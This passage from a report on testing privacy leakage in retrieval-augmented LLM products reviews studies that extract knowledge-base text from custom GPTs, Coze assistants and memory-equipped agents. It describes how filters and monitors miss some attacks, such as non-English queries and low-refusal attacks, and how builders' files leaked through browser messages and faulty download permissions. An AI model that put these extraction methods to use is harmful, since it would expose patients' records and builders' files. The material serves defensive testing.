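This also affects models other than the target. The embedding model receives every note, the attacker model receives the agent's answers, and a model that scores the answers may receive both the notes and the answers. All of these models have to run locally, which excludes the strongest closed models, so a tester can't determine how those would handle the same notes.

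The rules also make results harder to share. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tells researchers to treat anything derived from the notes as sensitive and to share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement. This presumably covers a log of successful extractions. Other teams with access can still repeat the test, but PhysioNet warned in June 2026 of significant delays in reviewing applications. Since 2025 it has also blocked some datasets for users in or affiliated with certain countries, including China and Russia, to comply with US law.

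### Putting invented names into real notes

Several teams have filled the gaps in MIMIC notes with invented identifiers, usually to test software that removes them. The resulting notes combine real clinical text with names that are safe to leak. The older MIMIC-III is easier to fill because its placeholders usually indicate what is missing, such as a last name or a date. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) used these labels to insert values generated by Faker into 2,000 discharge summaries.

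Random values can make a note incoherent, so *Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026) added two rules. A placeholder gets the same replacement wherever it recurs in a note, and all full dates shift by the same number of years, which preserves the time between events. In a check of 100 notes, the software classified all 4,632 placeholders. Some labels are still ambiguous. According to *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025), the label "name" in MIMIC-III can stand for a person, a place or a thing, so its software used a medical language model to fill those placeholders based on the rest of the sentence.

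MIMIC-IV's gaps are harder to fill because bare underscores don't show what was removed. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, filled about 59,000 of them in 1,000 discharge summaries. Rules inferred the type of each gap from the words around it, so a gap after "Dr." became a surname. In the half of the notes used for development, 41% of the gaps matched no rule. Burkin read a random 100 of these in context, judged that all stood for names, and filled the rest with names too. Up to 3% of the unmatched gaps could have stood for something else, by the same calculation as for planted records.

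The filled-in names may distort a test of a privacy filter. One detector found 99.3% of the identifiers whose type the rules had recognised, but only 40.7% of the names in the unmatched gaps. It had found about 96% of all identifiers in a separate set of nursing notes. Some of the unmatched gaps may be hard for any detector, but the way the names were put back in probably explains part of the low score. Badly placed names can make a filter look far too weak, a larger distortion than the slight overestimate that Faker names can cause.

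The choice of names also affects test results. In *Annotated MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for a study on deidentification of names*, Lim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) turned 100 summaries into templates and filled them from 16 sets of names that differed by gender, race, popularity and decade. The performance of most name-removal tools they tested differed significantly across these groups. A tester who fills every note with common English names could miss that a filter fails to protect patients with other names.

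*SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) saves testers this work. It contains 1,381 real notes from Stanford's hospitals, with 10,229 marked identifiers. Posada and colleagues replaced names with plausible ones, kept the format of record numbers, and shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90. They knew the original identifiers, so they did not have to guess what belonged in each gap. The main drawbacks for a leak test are that the whole dataset is about as small as the knowledge bases in the Pirates study, and that Posada and colleagues chose notes to be as varied as possible, which probably leaves out much of the repetition in a real archive.

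### Rewriting private text

An owner who cannot release private records might release artificial versions, each meant to keep the style and subject matter of its source, or seed, without revealing whose it was. Simple rephrasing does not achieve this. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) points out that a reworded record keeps enough of the original's meaning for an attacker to work out that the original was among the seeds.

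Their own method first masks identifiers such as phone numbers, then has a model write several more abstract versions of each seed. It scores each version's similarity to the seed, adds random noise to the scores and keeps the version with the highest resulting score. A language model then writes new texts from that version. Finally, the method discards texts that are too close to the originals or too easy for a trained model to predict, and masks identifiers again. In membership tests on research abstracts and Reddit posts about financial hardship, attackers did about as well as random guessing.

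The noise gives a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. If M is the process, and x and x′ are datasets that differ by one record, then for any set of outputs S

Pr[M(x) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in S] + δ

The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The second parameter, δ, is a very small allowance for failure. When ε is 0.5, including a record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 65%, apart from δ.

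In Ma and Rajtmajer's method, this guarantee covers only the choice between versions. Every version comes from the private seed, so any of them could contain a revealing detail. For their 8,948 Reddit training posts and an ε of 1, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8, while the similarity scores range only from 0 to 1. The choice is therefore close to random, so most of the practical protection must come from the abstraction and the filters.

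Yidan Sun and colleagues tested four other methods on nine datasets, including MIMIC discharge summaries. Their attacker saw only the synthetic text and tried to tell whether a particular unusual record had been among the seeds. With one method, the attacker could detect some membership on three datasets even at an ε of 0.5. Overall accuracy was low, and this was a bad case, since unusual records are the easiest to recognise. However, a leak would also most easily identify patients with unusual records, such as those with a rare disease.

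Privacy protection also made the generated text much less similar to the private data, and so less useful as a stand-in. Sun and colleagues measured similarity with MAUVE, a score on which 1 means that two collections are nearly indistinguishable. The best method scored 0.96 on MIMIC without privacy protection, but its scores fell close to zero on most of the datasets when protection was added. The formal privacy guarantee also does not cover anything the generating model learned about the private records in its original training.

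Rewritten private text makes sense mainly for an owner who can test it against the originals before releasing it. An outside tester will usually do better with records planted in public text, which pose no risk to the people in a private archive.

### Matching the data to the question

The most realistic data is also the hardest to obtain and share, so it makes sense to define the research question first and then choose the most accessible data that is sufficient to answer it.

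| Question | Least demanding data that can answer it | Main limit on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model copy text from its prompt? | Encyclopaedia articles newer than the model | The rate may differ for private-looking text |
| How much of a large archive can an attacker reach? | A public collection of similar size, with its near-duplicates left in | Depends on how closely the subjects match |
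| Does a short private fact leak, in any wording? | Planted records in public text | Applies to records like those planted |
| Does a filter block private details and still allow ordinary answers? | Invented records with labelled details, plus similar records without them | Invented names may be too easy or too hard to spot |
| Can staff read records beyond their authority? | Invented records with a list of who may see each one | Real access rules have more exceptions |
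| Can an attacker tell that a document is present? | A random split of a public collection without near-duplicates | Routine notes may be harder to tell apart |
| Can an attacker assemble one patient's history? | MIMIC-IV notes with the same invented name in all of a patient's notes | Only models that run locally |
| How much would this particular archive leak? | The archive itself, tested by its owner | Outsiders cannot check the result |

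## Carrying the result over to deployed systems

Most of the tests described so far ran on systems researchers had built themselves, usually with one knowledge base, one user and no monitoring. A product has accounts, permissions, usage limits and staff who can block a suspicious user. It also has web pages, file stores and tools through which text can leak even if the model never copies a passage into an answer. A laboratory result can therefore overstate or understate the risk in a product, and the few tests on real platforms include examples of both.

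### Tests on commercial platforms

Much of this work concerns OpenAI's GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT. Anyone can build one by writing instructions and uploading files, then publish it in a public store. Other users can ask it questions but are not supposed to get the files. Coze, from the Chinese company ByteDance, also lets people build and publish their own assistants.

Zhenting Qi and colleagues, who tested open models on new Wikipedia articles, also attacked the March 2024 versions of 25 GPTs from the GPT store, in fields such as law, finance, medicine and cyber security. All 25 output stored text, 17 after one query and the other eight after two, with about 750 words per query on average. The stored files belonged to the GPTs' builders, so the test needed no stand-in for private data. It measured only whether any text came out, not how much of a file did, and 750 words could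 be a whole file or two pages of a long manual.

Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe CopyBreakRAG, a later version of the RAGThief attack, in *Feedback-Guided Extraction of Knowledge Base from Retrieval-Augmented LLM Applications*. For ethical reasons, they attacked only assistants they had built themselves, two on GPTs and two on Coze. On each platform, one assistant held a sample of HealthCareMagic dialogues and the other the first five chapters of a Harry Potter novel. The attacker knew nothing about the contents in advance.

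Yu He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested a system that was less like a real product. They built their own laboratory retrieval system and connected it to commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

| Study | System attacked | Whose documents | Amount stored | Queries | Result |
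|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenting Qi and colleagues | 25 GPTs from the store | The builders' | Unknown | 1 or 2 each | Some text from all 25 |
| Zhenting Qi and colleagues | A Harry Potter GPT from the store | Seven published novels | 77,000 words in the novel they targeted | 100 | 41.73% of that novel |
| Zhenting Qi and colleagues | A GPT they built | Recent Wikipedia articles | 1,569,000 words | 100 | 3.22% |
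| Jiang and colleagues | Two GPTs they built | Medical dialogues; a novel | 25,000 tokens; 31,000 tokens | 200 each | 77%; 71% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Two Coze assistants they built | The same | The same | 200 each | 83%; 89% |
| Yu He and colleagues | Their own system with three commercial models | HealthCareMagic; Enron emails | 1,000 entries each | 300 each | 34.0–49.1%; 31.6–36.7% |

All these figures describe past versions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each released newer generations of models since, and a new model can make copying more or less likely. A platform's operator can also change how it searches files without telling developers. A result from a live product therefore needs a date, and Jiang and colleagues don't give one for their platform tests. The first version of their paper appeared in November 2024.

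### A real product with borrowed documents

A custom GPT loaded with HealthCareMagic is a real product holding stand-in data. Attacking it tests the platform's search, its hidden instructions and whatever filters the company runs, none of which a researcher can reproduce exactly outside the platform. Using a real product doesn't make the dialogues any more like a hospital's files. The dataset's cleaning also missed at least one doctor's name and specialty, which appear at the end of a dialogue that Jiang and colleagues print.

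Jiang and colleagues also ran the attack on a local system with the same texts, which allows a rare comparison between a laboratory test and a deployed product. With GPT-4 as the local model, 61% of the medical dialogues and 76% of the novel leaked. On GPTs, the figures were 77% and 71%. The order of the two texts was therefore wrong in the local test, and its figure for the medical dialogues was 16 points too low. Each local knowledge base held 100 passages, and the GPTs scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that those knowledge bases held 100 as well. With so few passages and apparently one run per assistant, the six-point gap between the two texts on GPTs could easily be due to chance, but the 16-point difference is less likely to be.

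The way GPTs handled files may explain part of the difference. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the messages that OpenAI's servers sent to users' browsers and found that the built-in search tool returned whole files, smallest first, until the total reached about 100,000 tokens. If GPTs worked this way when Jiang and colleagues tested them, either stand-in would have fitted in full, and the attacker would mainly have needed to make the model repeat it. The local system, by contrast, fetched three passages per query.

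In the real GPTs that Shen and colleagues examined, files averaged 117,686 tokens, about four times the length of either stand-in, and GPTs with files had four on average. A few huge files may have pulled up the average length. Even so, a recovery rate of 71% or 77% on a file of 25,000 to 31,000 tokens is weak evidence of the rate for a GPT that holds several textbooks.

Using Harry Potter to test a commercial model also raises the possibility that the model recited the text from memory. Jiang and colleagues argue that it did not, because the extracted passages broke off at the same arbitrary points where software had cut the stored text. That is decent evidence for the passages they show. Yu He and colleagues checked more directly by running their attack on the same models without a knowledge base, and it extracted nothing.

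The builder's instructions also affect the result. When Yu He and colleagues told the models not to disclose stored text, their reimplementation of the RAGThief attack extracted nothing from any of the four models they tested. Without that instruction, it had extracted 39.2% of the medical dialogues from GPT-4o mini. Their own attack fell only from 48.3% to 45.7% on the same model. The original RAGThief code was not public, and they rebuilt only its method of choosing subjects, so the zero probably understates how well the original attack by Jiang and colleagues would have done. But a tester who ran only the rebuilt version would have concluded that one line of instructions was enough to prevent extraction.

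### How much the size of the collection mattered

In two 100-query tests by Zhenting Qi and colleagues, the attack obtained a smaller share of the larger collection but more words from it. It extracted about 32,000 words (41.73%) of a 77,000-word novel and about 50,000 words (3.22%) of a Wikipedia collection about 20 times as long. The lower percentage alone does not show that large collections are safer.

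The percentages are also measured against different totals. The Harry Potter GPT held all seven novels, but the 41.73% is a share of the first one only. The series runs to roughly a million words, so the same 32,000 words would be about 3% of what that GPT stored, almost exactly the Wikipedia figure. The comparison is rough because the researchers had the GPT generate questions about the first novel and did not count text from the other six.

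The tests differed in at least two ways besides the size of the uploaded data. The questions about the novel went chapter by chapter, whereas those about Wikipedia were general. The model had also probably seen the novel in training but was unlikely to have seen the articles. A cleaner test of the effect of size would be to upload 77,000 words of the Wikipedia collection to one GPT and the whole collection to another, then ask both the same questions.

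### Who may read what

Laboratory systems usually have one user who isn't allowed to see anything, while a company has hundreds of employees who may each have different permissions. Of the 118 protection papers that Liu and colleagues surveyed, 26 mainly measure whether a system keeps restricted documents out of an answer, and 96% of those report an improvement. The results depend heavily on when the system checks permissions.

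A common design fetches the best-matching passages first and checks afterwards whether the user may read them. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which this design put unauthorised text in the model's context for 86.1% of basic queries. Only the model or a later filter can then keep that text from the user.

Simple arithmetic makes the high figure less surprising. Suppose each query fetches five passages, and the user has a 67% chance of being entitled to read each one, independently of the others. The chance that all five are permitted is 0.67⁵, or about 14%, so about 86% of queries would fetch at least one forbidden passage, even though the user is entitled to read most of the archive.

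The alternative is row-level security, in which the database applies the permissions and searches only the documents the user may read. Liu and colleagues cite work in which this reduced leaks between customers sharing a system from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If both figures come from 1,000 queries, leaks fell from two to none, which could be luck. The better argument for row-level security is that the model can't repeat text from other documents because the database never returns it.

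That argument holds only if the permission labels are right. According to the survey, some defences that combine ordinary search with a graph of linked facts remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were wrong. Systems that infer permissions from language also make mistakes. One filter that used AI to judge a user's role had an F1 score of 0.89, below the 0.93 to 0.94 of a simple fixed rule. Another, meant to protect confidential company projects, caught only 74.35% of the cases it should have when users did not name the project.

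Public records can stand in for private ones in tests of access control once each record has a list of permitted readers. The text of the records matters little. If every list is correct, the test measures only whether the software follows the lists. To measure the effect of wrong lists, a tester could deliberately introduce errors into 5% of them and count how many records reach the wrong person. A company would still have to audit its own lists to know how often they are wrong.

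Deletion also needs testing, because real archives remove documents and laboratory archives rarely do. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which the vectors of deleted documents stayed in the search index until the index was rebuilt. An attacker with access to the index could partly reconstruct the text. A tester can check for this by planting a record, deleting it and then searching for it.

### Customers as attackers

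Permissions don't stop an attacker who is allowed to read the documents. For example, a law firm that subscribes to a legal database may query it, but may not copy the database and sell it. Only 16 of the 118 surveyed papers model the attacker as an authorised user, while 47 model an outsider who can only send queries. Another 39 model someone who plants documents in the knowledge base.

A subscriber may legitimately copy a single passage from an archive, and the harm comes from the total amount copied. A test that treats every stored passage as secret would count the first permitted quotation as a leak. A better measure is how much of the archive one account can collect before the service stops it, compared with what ordinary customers collect. A public dataset can stand in for the archive in such a test, but it doesn't include customers' questions, so the tester has to invent them or take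 them from a real service's logs.

### Query limits and monitoring

GPTs had a limit of 40 prompts per three hours for each subscriber account when Shen and colleagues collected their data in 2024. At that rate, Jiang and colleagues' 200 queries would take at least 12 hours. The 4,305 attacks that extracted most of the patient chatbot's data in the Pirates study would take nearly two weeks, even at one query per attack. Using four accounts, as Shen and colleagues did, would cut that to a little over three days.

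A limit like this protects a large archive much better than a small one. A single account could finish Zhenting Qi and colleagues' 100 queries in six hours, but would need decades to thoroughly extract a million passages. The limit hardly affects membership inference. Naseh and colleagues' attack asks 30 questions about a document, which fits inside one three-hour window, and the attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* could be run several times in that window. Testers who report how many queries an attack needed should also report how long those queries would take under the product's own limit.

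Slowing an attack also gives the operator time to notice it. Several of the older attacks that Yu He and colleagues tried drew refusals on 99% or more of their queries when models had instructions to protect stored text. An operator could easily spot an account with 300 refusals in a row. Their own attack drew refusals on at most 7.7% of queries, so an operator would need some other sign, such as long answers that closely match stored documents.

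Automatic filters vary in effectiveness as much as attacks do. Jiang and colleagues tested a filter that compared answers with the stored text, and it lowered the leaked share by only one percentage point on each of two models. Liu and colleagues cite an input filter that blocked extraction attempts in English but left 7.5% leakage for queries in Arabic and 17.5% for Swahili, which a test in English alone would have missed.

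Monitoring is harder to test than filtering because it depends on what honest users do. Suppose a service has 10,000 users a day, one of whom is an attacker, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff would have to examine about 100 false alarms to find one real one, and might stop looking. A laboratory test in which every query comes from the attacker can measure how often the monitor catches attacks, but not how many alarms it raises on an ordinary day.

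### Agents that remember their users

Some agents store private text that nobody uploaded. They save past requests and fetch similar ones as examples to help with later tasks. A clinician's question about a patient can therefore end up in the prompt when somebody else uses the agent.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, first posted in February 2025) tested two agents with memory, both running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes and runs code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. RAP, a shopping agent, searches and clicks through Webshop, a simulated online store. Each agent's memory held 200 past requests, taken from the hospital dataset MIMIC-III for EHRAgent and from Webshop for RAP. The attacker knew roughly what each agent did and sent it 30 prompts.

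| | EHRAgent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Past requests fetched per prompt | 4 | 3 |
| Different requests fetched in 30 prompts | 55 | 27 |
| Different requests extracted | 50 | 26 |
| Coverage | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| Leaked share | 25% | 13% |

The model leaked nearly every stored request that reached it, so the leak was limited by how many different requests the attacker could make the agent fetch. That number depended on the search method. EHRAgent originally compared requests by spelling, counting the letter changes needed to turn one into another. When Wang and colleagues made it compare meanings instead, the number of requests extracted fell from 50 to 20. Switching the shopping agent from meaning to spelling raised the number from 26 to 46.

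The study also varied the size of the memory and concluded that larger memories carry more risk. For EHRAgent, the attack extracted 31 requests from a memory of 50 and 59 from a memory of 500. The leaked share fell from 62% to about 12%, so an average user's request was less likely to leak from the larger memory, although more users were affected.

When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4o in the shopping agent, the number of items extracted fell from 26 to 17. This was hardly a privacy gain, because the agent also completed only 8% of its ordinary shopping tasks, down from around 40%. A tester who measured only leakage might have recommended the weaker model.

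The shopping agent does not reply in chat, so it leaked stored requests through its actions, as search text in the online store. An attack that was not adapted to this extracted only six requests instead of 26, and a tester who read only written answers might have found none. In a real shop, the search terms would presumably also reach the shop's records. A log of an agent's actions should therefore include searches, form entries and messages.

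In both agents, all users shared one memory, and Wang and colleagues say that separate memories for each user would limit the damage. Their result applies to products that pool memories and is little evidence about products that keep them separate. A tester can use stand-in data to find out which kind a product is, by opening two accounts, making a request that contains an invented record number from one, and trying to obtain the number from the other. If the separation works, an attacker can't reach other users' memories, however skilled they are at making the agent fetch them.

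### Leaks in a live product

Shen and colleagues documented several leaks of real builders' files from GPTs. On 17 July 2024, they collected the store listings of 651,022 GPTs, 154,870 of which had files. They also recorded the network messages from 1,466 GPTs while questioning them. They reported their findings to OpenAI, which acknowledged them. The leaks had different causes, and none of those in the table required persuading the model to recite a passage in its answer.

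| Where the leak occurred | What got out | How common it was | Could a stand-in have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind the store listing | The number, types and identifiers of files | GPTs with files in the store | Yes, in a real GPT, if the tester read the data sent with the page |
| Messages to the user's browser | Titles and sizes, and often the full text | Full text of 55.3% of files in the GPTs tested | Yes, if the tester searched the messages as well as the answers |
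| Permission to download files | The original files | 284 of 296 GPTs with Code Interpreter; none of 154 without it | Yes, in a real GPT, from an account other than the builder's |

Code Interpreter lets a GPT run programs in a separate workspace, which also holds the builder's files. OpenAI meant only the builder to be able to download these files, but the permission check was faulty. Shen and colleagues could therefore obtain 1,177 of the 1,266 files in the GPTs that had Code Interpreter switched on.

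A public dataset, or a harmless text file with a planted sentence, would have been enough to find every leak in the table. But the tester would have needed the real product, because a home-made RAG system has no store listing or download permissions to get wrong. The tester would also have had to check for leaks outside the chat window. Jiang and colleagues tested a real product with stand-in data, but their score counted only text in the assistant's answers, so a GPT could have refused every query and scored zero while its servers sent the whole file to the attacker's browser.

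*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (May 2024) reported that when one user opened several GPTs in turn, the files of all of them were accessible from the last. A carefully protected GPT could therefore leak its files through someone else's badly protected one. A test for this fault needs at least two assistants, each with its own planted record, and one user who opens both. Testing a single assistant would miss it, whatever documents it held.

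Neither OpenAI's acknowledgement nor the 2024 figures establish whether these faults still exist. A builder can check a GPT today by uploading a worthless file and trying to retrieve it from a second account. Shen and colleagues also recommend switching off tools that the GPT doesn't need. Switching off Code Interpreter would have blocked the download route completely.

Stand-in files could not have revealed what builders were exposing. Shen and colleagues examined 566 original files and found that 28.8% were copyrighted. They included books from major publishers, training materials for certification exams that cost more than $2,000, and internal forms from a listed company worth about $400 million. Some of the builders probably had no right to upload the files, so the leak also harmed publishers who had never used a GPT.
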